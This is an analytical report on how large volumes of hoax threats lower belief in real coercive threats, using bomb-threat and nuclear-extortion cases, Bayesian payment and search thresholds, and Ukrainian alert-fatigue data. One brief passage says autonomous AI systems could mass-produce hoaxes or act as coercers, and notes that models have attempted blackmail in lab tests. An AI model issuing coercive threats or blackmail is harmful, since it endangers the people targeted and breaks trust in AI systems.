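# How a flood of hoax threats affects an agent holding a real threat

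## What a coercer needs and what hoaxes could change

A hoax threat is a threat or warning that its sender cannot or does not intend to carry out. Familiar examples are false reports of gunmen and nearly all telephoned bomb threats to schools. Some people who make real threats want something in return for holding off, such as money or access. Their demand reaches someone who has heard many like it, nearly all of them empty. The hoaxes might make the demand fail, because people don't give in to someone they think is bluffing. They might also help the person making the demand, by tying up the police or by making that person harder to pick out from the hoaxers.

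The difficulty is old. At 12:59 a.m. on 1 March 1971, a man rang the switchboard of the US Capitol and warned of an explosion there in half an hour. In Time magazine's version, he added, "You will get many calls like this, but this one is real." Thirty-three minutes later, a dynamite bomb wrecked a men's washroom on the Senate side, but nobody was hurt. The bombers belonged to the Weather Underground, a radical left group that opposed the Vietnam War.

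The caller's exact words are uncertain. *Placing Bomb Threats in Perspective* (Stewart, 2022), an article for the security firm TorchStone, gives a longer version in which he also told the operator to evacuate and named his grievance, the Nixon administration's involvement in Laos. *When the Left Attacked the Capitol* (Roberts, 2021) quotes only "This is real. Evacuate the building immediately." UPI (1971) reported that day the time of the call and the 30-minute deadline, both from the Capitol Police chief, but little else because the authorities refused to give details. It is therefore fairly certain that the caller said the threat was real, and somewhat less certain that he mentioned many other calls.

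The remark would have been accurate. *Weather Underground Bomb Rocks U.S. Capitol, 1971*, a local history by the Washington public broadcaster WETA, reports that Capitol operators had taken threatening calls from time to time and that every one had turned out to be a false alarm or a prank. One apparent false alarm came from the bombers. According to Roberts, they planted their device on Saturday 27 February, and it fell several feet as they lifted it into its hiding place. That night the group phoned in a warning. The police searched and found nothing, and the bomb did not go off on time, probably because the fall had broken the timer. To the police this must have looked like another prank. The bombers returned the next day, fixed the fault and phoned in another warning.

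After the second call, the police searched as many rooms as they could in half an hour. Seven minutes before the bomb went off, one man looked into the washroom that held it, saw nothing and moved on. One night is limited evidence, but on this account a history of false alarms did not stop the search, which failed because the police had too little time and bad luck.

### Coercers, targets and assessors

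A coercer is an agent that can carry out a threatened harm and demands something for not doing so. The man on the telephone is a poor example because he did not offer to call off the bomb in return for anything. He wanted the building empty, and presumably wanted attention for a protest.

A criminal who called himself "The Bishop" comes closer. Stewart recounts that between 2005 and 2007 the Bishop sent bomb components to several financial institutions and threatened to send live bombs unless certain stocks reached prices he had set. He was a coercer if he was able and willing to send live bombs; otherwise the threat was an elaborate hoax, and the people opening the parcels couldn't be sure which. The target is the person or body from whom the coercer demands something, in this case the institutions. The concession is what the coercer demands, in this case a stock price. The assessor is whoever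 judges whether the person making the threat means it, such as the police, a company's security team or, where the stakes are national, a government committee. A coercer's leverage is its power to obtain the concession because the target believes the threat.

The target of a threat and its assessor are often different people. A school may receive one serious-sounding threat in ten years, while a national police force sees a great many and knows how few came to anything. A message that terrifies the school can therefore seem routine to the police.

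A precaution is a protective step that gives the coercer nothing it asked for, such as a search or an evacuation. Precautions are easy to confuse with concessions, because both are ways of taking a threat seriously. In December 2015 the Los Angeles school district received a threat from the "Evacuation Squad", whose hoaxes, by Stewart's account, came with a demand for payment in Bitcoin. The district closed all its schools, which affected more than 640,000 students, and a city bus struck and killed one of them, a 17-year-old, on the way home. New York's schools received a very similar email the same day, judged it implausible and ignored it. Closing the Los Angeles schools was a very expensive precaution, but it gave the sender no Bitcoin.

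An assessor can disbelieve a threat and still act on it. *Evaluating and Responding to Violent Extremist Hoax Threats* (2024), a Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team guide from three US security agencies, describes a minor who posted threats against mosques in Oslo during Ramadan that year. Norwegian police quickly concluded that the threat was not credible, but officers across the country still carried arms, and police kept more officers at the city's mosques until Ramadan ended. The team thinks the sender probably wanted to intimidate local Muslims and waste police resources. Precautions like these serve a hoaxer with those aims, but a coercer who wants money gains nothing from them.

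### Threats, warnings and attacks without notice

A coercive threat is conditional. The Bishop threatened to send live bombs only if the prices fell short, and a coercer would usually rather collect than act. Someone who sends a warning means that the bomb will go off regardless, and wants people out of the way. An attacker who gives no notice needs the victims to stay where they are. Stewart, who classifies bombers by purpose, observes that those who want to kill do not call ahead, while those who want damage or attention without deaths often do.

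Stewart uses "warning" for messages about real bombs and "bomb threat" only for hoaxes. This distinction works for most of the cases he discusses, but it leaves out the coercer, who has a working bomb and demands something in return for not setting it off.

The gap matters in practice, because Stewart's signs of a genuine message are the signs of a genuine warning. Warnings tend to be direct and specific, he writes, with a deadline long enough for an evacuation and too short for a disposal team. Hoaxes tend to be vague about where the bomb is and when it will explode. But a man who wants people to leave has every reason to say where the danger lies, whereas a coercer loses its hold as soon as the police find the device. It may well stay vague on just the points that make a warning sound real. An assessor who learned the trade on warnings could then file a real coercer among the hoaxers. (This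 is an argument from incentives; Stewart's cases do not test it.)

Someone sending a warning also needs less belief from the recipient than someone demanding a concession. A warning succeeds once people leave, and people will leave a building even if they only weakly believe the threat, since an hour in the car park is usually a small burden. Stewart thinks organisations underestimate that burden, and that many evacuate largely to protect themselves from blame, but these are further reasons they act without much belief. A concession is a greater burden, so the target has to be much surer the threat is real before making one. Hoaxes that lower belief by a moderate amount could therefore make a demand for money fail while a warning still empties the building.

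A coercer needs the target to believe that the harm will follow a refusal and that it will not follow payment. Hoaxes undermine the second belief too. Suppose forty senders each claim to hold the same stolen files and demand money to keep them private. A company that is certain the files were stolen may still refuse all forty, because it could pay thirty-nine of them and remain exposed to the one that has the files.

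### Three aims that pull apart

A dangerous agent may want to win a concession, do harm or stay hidden from investigators, and it often wants more than one of these. A single hoax can help with one aim and hinder another.

In 1998 the attackers at a school in Jonesboro, Arkansas, pulled a fire alarm to bring teachers and students outside, then shot at them. The trick worked because people believed the alarm, and a long run of false alarms beforehand would probably have made it less reliable. The same run would help an attacker who gives no warning and uses no trick, because police would spend time on other people's hoaxes and he has no threats of his own that people need to believe. It would hurt a bomber who phones ahead to avoid deaths, since a disbelieved warning may kill the people he meant to spare.

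The coercer's aims conflict. It wants the target to recognize its threat as real, but it doesn't want the police to identify it as the sender. Anything that makes its message look like all the others makes the sender harder to identify, but also makes the target less likely to believe the threat. Disbelief is also risky for a target that refuses to pay, because a coercer with the means to act may do so to prove that it can.

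Hoaxes could alter a coercer's position in four ways. Discounting means believing each threat less because most threats are hoaxes, and it can be entirely rational. Desensitisation means responding less after repeated alarms than the evidence justifies, as when office workers stop getting up for the fire bell. Hoaxes also exhaust investigators, because every empty threat they cannot dismiss at once takes up some of their limited time. Finally, hoaxes provide cover, because the real coercer's message and the trail leading back from it are hidden among many that look alike.

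Discounting and desensitisation both reduce the coercer's leverage, and desensitisation also makes people less likely to respond to a real warning. Cover helps the coercer stay hidden. Exhaustion could help or hurt the coercer. Overworked investigators catch fewer coercers, but they also take longer to confirm to a target that a threat is real, and a target can more easily refuse a demand when nobody has confirmed the threat behind it.

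### The supply of hoaxes by late 2026

Hoaxes were easy to carry out even before voice cloning. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team calls hoax threats "low-cost, low-risk tactics" and notes that they may divert attention and drain public safety resources. One example is swatting, which means reporting a false emergency so that armed police go to an unsuspecting person's location. A Texas-based leader of the extremist group Atomwaffen Division carried out more than 130 swatting attacks in 2018 and 2019, against targets that included a US Cabinet official and an Islamic center. He went to prison for 41 months, so hoaxing does carry some risk.

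A convincing hoax does not need AI, either. The Associated Press (2025) reported that callers claimed there were gunmen on one US campus after another at the start of the 2025 academic year. Some calls had the sound of gunshots in the background. Universities texted everyone to "run, hide, fight" and officers swarmed the grounds, but none of the recent cases involved a gunman. The University of Arkansas cancelled classes for the day.

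AI has given hoaxers new ways to trick people into reporting false emergencies in good faith. *AI scams create new risks for police* (Axios, 2025) describes a case from Lawrence, Kansas, in November 2025. A woman received a call from her mother's number, and the caller said her mother was being threatened with a gun. In the background she heard a voice that sounded like her mother's. She rang 911, and police tracked the phone and pulled over a car, but the call proved to be an AI scam. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team advises call-takers to listen for a demeanour or background noise that does not match the reported crisis, but the woman would have passed that check because she was truly frightened. AI-generated pictures of intruders have also tricked people into calling the police. Police in Yonkers, New York, complained in a post quoted by Good Morning America of racing with lights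 and sirens to break-ins that were pranks. Hoaxers can also use synthetic voices to call dispatchers directly, and Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine for call centres, warned that these voices could make fraudulent emergency calls more convincing and harder to detect.

The school threats that spread in late August 2026 were easy to make but not very convincing. Images and videos, many of them AI-made, showed a sinister version of the Cat in the Hat, the children's book character, lurking outside homes and schools. ABC News's *What parents should know about the 'Cat in the Hat' social media trend* (2026) reports that some posts named particular schools or students and suggested that the character was "coming for" them. Children edited and reposted the clips to make the character appear in their own neighbourhood, according to FOX 4's *Viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend sparks school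 safety concerns in Texas*. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend prompts warning from Georgia police* reports that one high school in Louisville, Kentucky, closed on 31 August over a post. Louisville police had found no credible threat but kept investigating reports.

Even a crude hoax can draw a police response, as one did in Grand Junction, Colorado. Police there learned on a Friday of a post suggesting that someone in costume would appear at a middle school. They put extra officers at that school and at the high school the same day, and concluded with school security staff that there was no credible threat. By Monday they had arrested a 14-year-old. FOX 4 reported that more than ten juveniles had been arrested nationwide. The many similar posts evidently did little to hide these senders, although a teenager joining a trend is probably much easier to trace than a careful extortionist.

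Autonomous AI systems, which pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, can produce hoaxes at very little cost per message. One of them might also be the coercer, since some models have attempted blackmail in laboratory tests. A target would then have to distinguish that system's demand from those of people or other machines pretending to be it.

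## How hoaxes lower belief in a real threat

An assessor with a threat on the desk wants to know how likely it is to be real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, answers this most simply in odds:

odds after reading the message = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

The odds before reading the message come from the base rate, the share of all threats received that are real. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the message is if the threat is real than if it is a hoax. When real coercers and hoaxers send identical messages, the ratio is 1 and the assessor's estimate stays at the base rate.

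Suppose police receive ten identical threats, one of them real. They should give each a 10% chance of being real. If ninety more hoaxes then arrive with the same wording, that chance falls to 1%, even though the real coercer has done nothing differently. Even a perfectly careful assessor would discount the real threat in this way.

One threat is still real however many hoaxes are added, so a police chief should worry as much as before that something will blow up this week. But the hoaxes lower belief in each individual message, and a coercer can't get what it demands unless the target believes the message it sent.

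### How sure a government must be before it responds

Brown (2015), in *The Bomber Who Calls Ahead*, a political science dissertation on militants who phone in warnings before their bombs explode, worked out when a government should act on such a call. In his model a militant group may or may not have an attack under way. The government hears a warning and decides whether to mobilise, which means sending police, clearing the area and looking for the bomb. Four quantities settle the matter:

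- G is the cost of mobilising, which the government pays whether or not there is a bomb. It can be very large. In December 1991 a threat from the Irish Republican Army (IRA) shut London's commuter railways and cost £50 million by Brown's account, though only one small bomb went off.
- D1 is the damage an attack does if the government does not mobilise.
- D2 is the smaller damage the attack does if the government does mobilise, so D1 − D2 is the damage that mobilising saves.
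- Z is the political penalty for ignoring a warning that turns out to be true.

Call the government's belief that the warning is real θ. If it mobilises, it loses G for certain and D2 with probability θ. If it stays put, it loses D1 + Z with probability θ. Mobilising is the better choice when G + θD2 is less than θ(D1 + Z), which rearranges to

θ > G / (D1 − D2 + Z)

If mobilising costs 1, saves 15 and spares the government a political penalty of 5, the government will mobilise when it thinks the probability of an attack is above 1/20, or 5%. Without the political penalty, the threshold would be 1/15, or nearly 7%. Officials incur the penalty only if someone warned them, so a government that puts the chance of an attack at 6% would mobilise only if it had received a warning.

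Pranks enter through the belief. Let α be the chance that an attack is under way, and ω the chance that a prankster phones in a warning when the militants have sent none. Suppose the militants are truthful, so they warn whenever they attack and never otherwise. The government then hears a warning either because there is an attack, with probability α, or because there is no attack and a prankster has called, with probability (1 − α)ω. The belief that a warning is real is the attack's share of the total:

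θ = α / (α + (1 − α)ω) = α / (α(1 − ω) + ω)

This example uses α = 0.02 and the 5% threshold, both illustrative. With no pranks, a warning is certain to be real. The first few pranks lower belief the most. It falls to about one half at ω = 0.02 and to 17% at ω = 0.1. The government keeps responding until ω passes about 0.39, where belief drops below 5%. A fairly honest group of militants can therefore lose most of its credibility and still cause an evacuation.

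In this model, belief never falls below its starting value, α. Even if a prankster calls every time, a warning leaves the government's belief at 2%. A government whose threshold for responding is below 2%, perhaps because voters would never forgive it for ignoring a true warning, will respond however many pranksters there are. Militants who phone in false warnings whenever they have no bomb push belief down to α even without pranksters. However, Brown also finds that frequent pranks can make militants more truthful.

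The floor exists because Brown's government hears at most one warning at a time. In a flood of threats against different places, belief in each can keep falling as the number of hoaxers grows.

### Why payments stop before searches do

Brown's militants get what they want when the street is cleared as a precaution. A coercer wants a concession instead, so its target has to make a different calculation. The numbers below are again illustrative.

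Suppose N threats arrive that nobody can tell apart, and exactly one is real. The real one would cause 10,000 in damage. Each sender demands 100, and paying the real sender averts the damage half the time, since it may strike anyway. Paying any one sender is then worth 10,000 × 0.5 / N, or 5,000/N, on average. That exceeds the price of 100 only if N is below 50.

The target can also search the place each sender has threatened. A search costs 5 and saves 4,000 if the threat is real. Its average value is 4,000/N, which exceeds 5 when N is below 800.

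| Number of threats | Chance that each is real | Value of paying one (price 100) | Value of one search (price 5) | What the target should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 250 | 200 | Search and pay |
| 200 | 0.5% | 25 | 20 | Search only |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 2.5 | 2 | Neither |

When there are between 50 and 800 threats, the target searches every site and pays none of the senders. At 200 threats, searching every site costs 1,000 and saves 4,000, while paying every sender would cost 20,000 to avert 5,000. The target has to be 2% sure that a threat is real before it pays, but only 0.125% sure before it searches.

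Searching also makes paying less attractive. After a search, the expected damage from the real threat falls from 10,000 to 6,000, so a payment is worth at most 3,000/N and the limit drops from 50 threats to 30. If all the senders threaten the same building, one search covers every threat, so hoaxes don't discourage searching. They still discourage payment, because each sender wants its own 100.

As threats multiply, a target may stop searching before it stops paying. If each sender demanded 5 instead of 100, paying would make sense up to 1,000 threats, past the point where searching stops. A small demand and an expensive evacuation could tempt a target to pay rather than evacuate.

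Paying also attracts more demands, an effect these figures don't include. In *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*, Smith and Varese model protection rackets in which shopkeepers pay because they fear the Mafia's ability to punish them. Their willingness to pay draws in "fakers", criminals who use the Mafia's reputation to demand money too, and the shopkeepers then try to filter them out. In the terms used above, every payment tends to increase N. Searches may encourage hoaxers who enjoy the disruption, but they give nothing to hoaxers who want money.

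A wave of emails in December 2018 nearly matches the middle row of the table. The senders claimed to have put explosives in the recipient's building and demanded $20,000 in Bitcoin. Organisations across the United States evacuated and called the police. Cisco Talos, a security research group, traced 17 of the senders' Bitcoin addresses and found that only two had received anything, in transactions of less than a dollar each. The recipients took precautions but made essentially no concessions. They may have had other reasons to refuse (few organisations can send $20,000 in Bitcoin within a working day), and all of these threats were empty. But a real bomber who sent the same email that day would presumably have collected just as little.

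### Do catastrophic threats compel at any odds?

One objection is that if the harm is large enough, paying looks sensible however unlikely the threat is. If the damage is 10 million instead of 10,000, the limit on paying rises from 50 threats to 50,000. A target that received 1,000 such threats should apparently pay them all, spending 100,000 to avert an average loss of 5 million.

This assumes that the number of threats stays the same when the stakes rise. A hoaxer can claim to have a nuclear bomb as easily as a pipe bomb, and if hoaxers learn that targets give in to nuclear threats, they will make nuclear threats. Real nuclear bombs are also much harder to get. If the claimed harm rises a thousandfold and the share of senders who could cause it falls a thousandfold, the target's expected loss per threat is unchanged.

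The target also can't be sure that yielding will avert the catastrophe. A coercer with a nuclear weapon still has it after the target pays, and can demand payment again. If paying works one time in a thousand instead of one time in two, the limit in the 10-million case falls from 50,000 threats to 100. The money might even help a coercer finish a weapon it had been bluffing about. If yielding makes the catastrophe more likely on balance, higher stakes strengthen the case for refusing.

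The United States has had about 350 domestic nuclear extortion threats since 1970, and virtually all were hoaxes, according to Cameron Reed in an article for a physics audience based on a 2012 talk. In one of the earliest hoaxes, in 1970, the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a note on his windshield demanding money and safe passage out of the country. The writer, who turned out to be 14, claimed to have hidden a uranium bomb in the city. A follow-up note included a drawing of the device, which an expert judged roughly accurate.

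In 1974 somebody threatened to set off a nuclear weapon in Boston unless paid $200,000. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) describes the search as a debacle in which the scientists and their equipment landed at different airports and the team lacked power drills to fit the radiation detectors into its rented vans. In response, President Gerald Ford started what became the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a federal unit of scientists who look for such bombs. The next year an extortionist demanded $30 million to spare New York. The letter came with a drawing by someone who evidently knew some nuclear physics. The FBI left a parcel of fake money at the drop site, but nobody came for it.

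By 1986 the FBI had investigated more than 70 nuclear threats and the search team had responded to 20 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit*. When someone demanded $100,000 from the Union Oil Company, forty people with radiation detectors searched for three days. Mobilising for every threat would have been a vast waste of resources, as Reed puts it, and in 1978 the government's weapons scientists set up a programme to judge threats before a search team was sent. Two teams separately assess whether the sender has the resolve, the technical ability and a workable plan. Officials therefore assessed every threat, which took fewer resources than searching, and searched for only a minority. They did not consider the possibility of a nuclear explosion enough reason to search every time, or to meet the sender's demands.

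There is a good case, however, that very large stakes justify expensive precautions even at low odds. In the 10-million example, a precaution that costs 500 and averts 40% of the damage makes sense up to 8,000 threats. Precautions also don't depend on the coercer's promise, because a search that finds the bomb works whether or not the sender is honest. And a run of hoaxes doesn't prove that the next threat is empty. Even if none of Reed's 350 senders had a working bomb, the record would only rule out rates above about 1 in 120 (at the usual 95% confidence), and a rate near that is worrying when the harm is a destroyed city. On this reasoning, the search team's budget was cheap even after it rose from $1.5 million to $8.7 million in the decade before 1986.

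The weak point in this case is that the precaution may not work. According to the Los Angeles Times, an international task force that wanted the team expanded also warned that finding a shielded nuclear weapon in a city would be "virtually impossible". If a search averts 0.1% of the damage instead of 40%, it is still worth doing at 20 threats but no longer at 8,000. Large stakes can therefore justify spending a lot on precautions that have a fair chance of helping, but they do much less to justify a concession whose effect depends on an extortionist's goodwill.

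### How evidence restores belief

Hoaxes lower belief in a real threat this much only when the threats look alike. Suppose one threat in 1,000 is real, and the assessor then finds evidence about one of them that is 100 times more likely if that threat is real than if it is a hoax. The evidence raises the odds that the threat is real from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%.

If the real coercer is sure to show the evidence and 1% of the 999 hoaxers can show it too, about ten hoaxers will. This narrows the assessor's candidates from 1,000 to about eleven.

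A belief of 9% is far above the thresholds in the payment example, which are 0.125% for searching and 2% for paying. The target should now do both, although it would have done neither at one in 1,000. A likelihood ratio of about 20 would have been enough to make payment worthwhile. A single good piece of evidence can restore the leverage that a flood of hoaxes takes away from a coercer.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how likely hoaxers are to produce it, as well as how likely a real coercer is. If 10% of hoaxers can produce it, its likelihood ratio falls to 10 and belief in the threat reaches only about 1%, which is enough to justify a search but not a payment. The Orlando drawing impressed an expert, but if a 14-year-old could make it, many other people could too, so its likelihood ratio can't have been very high.

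In 1979, the manager of a General Electric nuclear plant in North Carolina found a letter and a vial of an unknown substance outside his office. The writer claimed to have stolen more than 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and demanded $100,000. The plant checked its stock and confirmed that the uranium was missing. A hoaxer who had never been near the uranium could not have caused that loss, so the long record of nuclear hoaxes hardly mattered after that. The evidence also helped the police. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, analysts inferred that the writer probably worked at the plant, and an employee was soon in custody and leading the authorities to the uranium in a nearby field.

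Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) describe the same process formally in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. A receiver revises its belief after reading the message, then again after seeing the output of an imperfect lie detector. If honest and deceptive senders all send the same message, only the detector's output changes the belief. Suppose a screening test flags 90% of hoaxes and wrongly flags 10% of real threats. Real threats are then nine times as likely to pass as hoaxes (90% against 10%), so a pass raises the receiver's belief that a threat is real from 0.1% to about 0.9%. A fail makes the threat about nine times less likely to be real, but one real threat in ten will fail.

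Their results about how senders behave apply less well here, because every sender in their game gains when the receiver guesses wrong. Unlike those senders, a real coercer gains when the target guesses right, so it has a reason to supply evidence.

Being believed doesn't guarantee payment either. In August 1980, men posing as delivery workers left a metal box holding nearly half a ton of dynamite in Harvey's casino near Lake Tahoe. They asked in a note for $3 million in return for the switch settings that would let someone move the bomb safely. The threat was credible regardless of how many such threats are hoaxes. Technicians studied the box for more than 30 hours, cleared the building and tried to disable the bomb by remote control. It exploded and demolished much of the casino, though Reed notes that nobody was injured.

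### The school emails of December 2015

On 15 December 2015, Los Angeles closed its schools because of an emailed threat, while New York received a nearly identical email and kept its schools open. *What's in the Bogus Email Threatening NYC, LA Schools* (Ross, 2015) quotes the New York email. Its author claimed to be a devout Muslim who had been bullied at a local high school and had joined a jihadist cell. He wrote that bombs were already in lockers at several schools, that every school in the district was a target, and that the attack would include nerve gas. William Bratton, the New York police commissioner, called the email "almost exactly the same" as the one sent to Los Angeles.

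*Mayor de Blasio and Commissioner Bratton Hold Media Availability* (New York City Office of the Mayor, 2015) records the press conference at which New York's officials gave their reasons that day. Mayor Bill de Blasio said that the email was generic and outlandish and had gone to many school systems at once. Bratton added that the author had written Allah without a capital A, which he thought no jihadist would do, and that the plot resembled the television series *Homeland*. The existence of copies was probably the strongest clue, because a sender who claims to have bombs in every school in several cities is almost certainly lying about most of them, and an assessor has little reason to think that their own city is the exception. But this clue helps only an assessor who knows about the other copies.

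Kerchner (2015) reports that the Los Angeles police chief, Charlie Beck, by contrast, found the targeting information specific enough to recommend closing the schools. Such detail now looks like weak evidence of a real threat, since the New York email was specific about New York. Anyone sending the same text to several districts can change the name of the city.

Los Angeles also started from a higher base rate, or at least its officials felt that it did. Two weeks earlier, a married couple had shot 14 people dead in nearby San Bernardino. PBS News Hour's *Terror threat shuts down schools across Los Angeles* reports that the schools superintendent, Ramon Cortines, cited recent events when he explained the closure. A recent massacre nearby is a fair reason to raise one's estimate of another, but it is also a reason to expect more hoaxes, which brings the estimate for any single email back down.

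Then there is the threshold. Closing the schools cost the district $29 million in state funding, according to ABC7's *LAUSD schools lose $29M, reopen under increased security after threat* (2015), although the state said it might reimburse the money. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an attack would have killed as many people as the one in San Bernardino, that closing would have saved them all, and that each life is worth $10 million, in the region of what US agencies use. The damage averted is $140 million, and with no political penalty the district should have closed only if it was more than 20% sure. For an attack ten times as deadly, 2% would have been enough. (The $29 million leaves out what the closure cost parents, so the true thresholds were higher.)

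The political penalty Z lowers these figures, perhaps by a lot. "I, as the superintendent, am not going to take the chance," Cortines said of students' lives. In *DOS Attack Against Los Angeles Schools*, the security writer Bruce Schneier gives a less flattering explanation of such decisions, that officials who overreact waste everyone's time, while those who underreact may lose their jobs. In New York, de Blasio treated closing as itself a failure, a "huge disservice to our nation", which amounts to a higher G. Schanzer (2015), in *Americans Need to Stop Overreacting to Terror Alerts*, proposed that police set a fairly high bar for credibility because shutdowns are so disruptive, and that public officials back the police's judgement "right or wrong". If officials did this, Z would shrink and closures would become rarer.

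The two decisions differed partly because of confusion and haste, not just because officials carefully weighed different information. A later internal report, which ABC7 described, found the closure unnecessary and blamed much of it on a confused chain of command. Cortines heard about the email some seven hours after it arrived and decided instantly. With more time, he might have learned about New York's copy.

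Other districts had that advantage two days later, when similar emails reached Miami, Houston, Dallas, San Francisco, Las Vegas and several more. Most discounted the threat enough to keep their schools open, but still took less disruptive precautions. Houston sent out dogs trained to find explosives, and San Francisco inspected every school, according to the Associated Press' *Schools in several states threatened on heels of LA closure*. In Florida, investigators dismissed the emails as too general and ungrammatical, according to sources quoted in the Miami Herald's *‘Less than credible’ threat fails to close down Miami-Dade, Broward schools*. But some smaller districts, including Nashua, New Hampshire, closed in the following weeks, according to Education Week's *Education News in Brief* (2016).

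When Los Angeles schools received another emailed threat in March 2016, officials walked through the schools, found nothing and held classes as usual (Los Angeles Times, *L.A. Unified keeps schools open after 'non-credible' threat*, 2016). The change fits the arithmetic, since a similar email had recently proved to be a hoax and a walk-through costs far less than a closure. But the district had also been criticized for three months for closing over the earlier email, and it would not explain how it had judged the new one. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the change came from lower belief in the threat and how much from a higher threshold for closing.

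## Whether people and agencies stop responding after many false alarms

Someone who ignores an alarm after a hundred false ones may be discounting it with good reason, or may be desensitised and slower to respond than the evidence warrants. An onlooker cannot tell which, because the behaviour looks the same in both cases.

More accurate alarms should get people who discount alarms to respond again, but may do little for people who are desensitised. Researchers can test which is happening by comparing where responses weaken. If people are discounting alarms, their response should weaken most where false alarms are most common, and hardly at all where alarms are usually right. If they are desensitised, it should weaken wherever there have been many alarms, accurate or not.

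*Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of how North Korean defectors in China live with the risk of surveillance, makes a similar distinction. Some defectors relaxed because they had learned something concrete about the danger, and their precautions became more precise. Others relaxed only because time had passed and nothing bad had happened. That is poor evidence of safety for them, since a mistake may do no harm until somebody inspects their phone months later. This second group had heard no alarms at all, so vigilance can evidently fade without false ones.

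### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The most detailed evidence of how people actually behave, rather than how they say they would, comes from the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Air Alert, a smartphone app that two Ukrainian companies built with government support, sounds a loud warning when an attack on the user's region seems imminent. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) matched 3,256 of these alerts, from mid-March to the end of September 2022, with location records from about 17 million phones, around 60% of the country's mobile devices.

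For each alert, the researchers measured how far phones moved each minute, from ten minutes before the alert to thirty minutes after. Movement was steady before the alert, so people were not anticipating it, and jumped once the alert went out. The researchers interpret the jump as people hurrying to shelter.

The jump shrank as the war went on. It was large from March through June but much smaller from July to September. It shrank in both cities and rural areas, though less in rural areas.

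People do not seem to have moved less because they had found better places to hide. If they had switched to basements and nearby bunkers, their phones would have moved down rather than sideways. Phones did lose altitude after alerts in the first two months, but this effect had fallen to roughly zero by the last period. The "rule of two walls", which means staying indoors with at least two walls between oneself and the street, does not seem to explain the decline either. The researchers looked separately at phones that stayed at least 100 metres from home throughout the alert and at phones that were already on the move. Few of their owners could have been sheltering at home, yet their response declined almost identically. The government had also been publicising the rule since 16 March, too early to explain a decline in the summer.

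To test whether false alarms led people to discount later alerts, Van Dijcke and colleagues calculated how often recent alerts in each area had not been followed by an attack, and split the alerts at the median. Response declined about as much in areas with fewer false alarms as in areas with more, whereas discounting predicts that people in areas with fewer would have kept responding. The result was the same whether "recent" meant the past 14, 7 or 3 days.

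Early in the war, people who had recently spent a lot of time under alert responded like those who had spent little. Later, they responded less than those with little exposure, although the researchers describe the decline as only "marginally greater" in their discussion. They conclude that the cause was alert fatigue, which is close to what this report calls desensitisation.

They also estimated how the alerts and the fatigue affected casualties. They measured how strongly movement after an alert was associated with fewer casualties early in the war, then used this to estimate what would have happened if people had moved less or more. They estimated that if no one had moved after alerts, there would have been 1,617 more civilian casualties, equal to 45% of those recorded. If people would have done some sheltering even without alerts, the figure falls to 1,269, or 35%. These are about 31%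 and 26% of the casualties that would have happened without the alerts. If fatigue had not set in and people had kept responding as they did at first, a further 8% to 15% of the casualties in the later periods might not have happened.

### Other explanations for the decline

The study gives strong evidence that the response fell by more than local false alarms can explain, but something other than fatigue could have caused the extra drop.

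One reason is that people may not know how often their local alerts are false. Residents of two regions could both believe that half the alerts are false when the true figures are 30% and 70%. They would then discount alerts equally, and a comparison based on the true figures would find no difference in how they respond. Research on tornado warnings, described below, suggests that people judge this very poorly.

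People could also have learned how dangerous an alert was to them personally, as distinct from whether an attack followed somewhere in the region. Nobody knew this in March 2022, but by September many Ukrainians had lived through dozens of alerts. The figures above imply roughly one recorded casualty per alert, in areas that often held hundreds of thousands of people. A person who worked this out might reasonably have stopped running to a shelter each time, but millions of such decisions together could lead to hundreds of casualties.

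The burden of responding also grows with the number of alerts. Zoh, Kelm and Garasym (2026), in *How air raid alerts are paralyzing Kyiv*, counted 46 alerts in the capital from 27 to 30 August 2026, with a record 14 hours under alert on the first day. They point out that four one-hour alerts disrupt work more than one four-hour alert, because people have to stop, go to the shelter, come back and start again each time. Someone who did this at every alert might lose their job. This burden raises the threshold for taking a precaution, even if each alert is as believable as the first.

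On days in 2022 when the government also issued a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence, people responded to local alerts about 50% more strongly than usual for the period. The warnings may have reduced fatigue, or people may have been reacting sensibly to better evidence. A second result from that year is harder to explain as discounting. Within the same alert region, people 275 kilometres further from the front line responded about half as strongly, although the rule for sounding an alert was the same and the researchers expected little difference in the chance of a bombing. How close the war felt seems to have mattered, as well as how likely an attack was.

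The likeliest reading is a mixture in which desensitisation plays a substantial part.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (Collett-White, 2026) reports that more than four years into the war, some Ukrainians still rush to a shelter while others ignore the sirens out of fatigue. It describes a six-year-old whose home was hit in an attack on the city. Alerts had not caused her panic before, but after the attack she begged to go to the shelter whenever one sounded. The Kyiv Independent describes something similar in Odesa, where some residents of a damaged area start sheltering again in the days after a major attack. A nearby hit seems to restore, at least for a while, much of the response that people had lost over months of sirens.

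The evidence for fatigue is weaker in Israel. A military official told The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens* that some people leave shelters early or keep driving, but that there was no clear sign of a large decline in response. The official had also noticed that people pay attention after a hit close by. This account is weak evidence that people still respond, because an official responsible for a warning system has reasons to say that the public trusts it. The army had narrowed its early warnings, partly to protect public trust, and now divides the country into around 1,700 zones. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a mother in Tel Aviv who no longer has to wake her children at every siren, because alerts have stopped covering the whole city. These changes show that the army sees false alarms as harmful and is trying to reduce them.

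On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, including some who had not received the alert. Most were still motivated to follow earthquake warnings and tolerated false ones well, even after a year of near-daily missile alerts. They were noticeably more tolerant of false missile alerts than of false earthquake alerts. However, this was Israel's first public earthquake alert, so the survey is weak evidence of how people would react after many false ones. It also measured attitudes, which may differ from what people do when an alert arrives.

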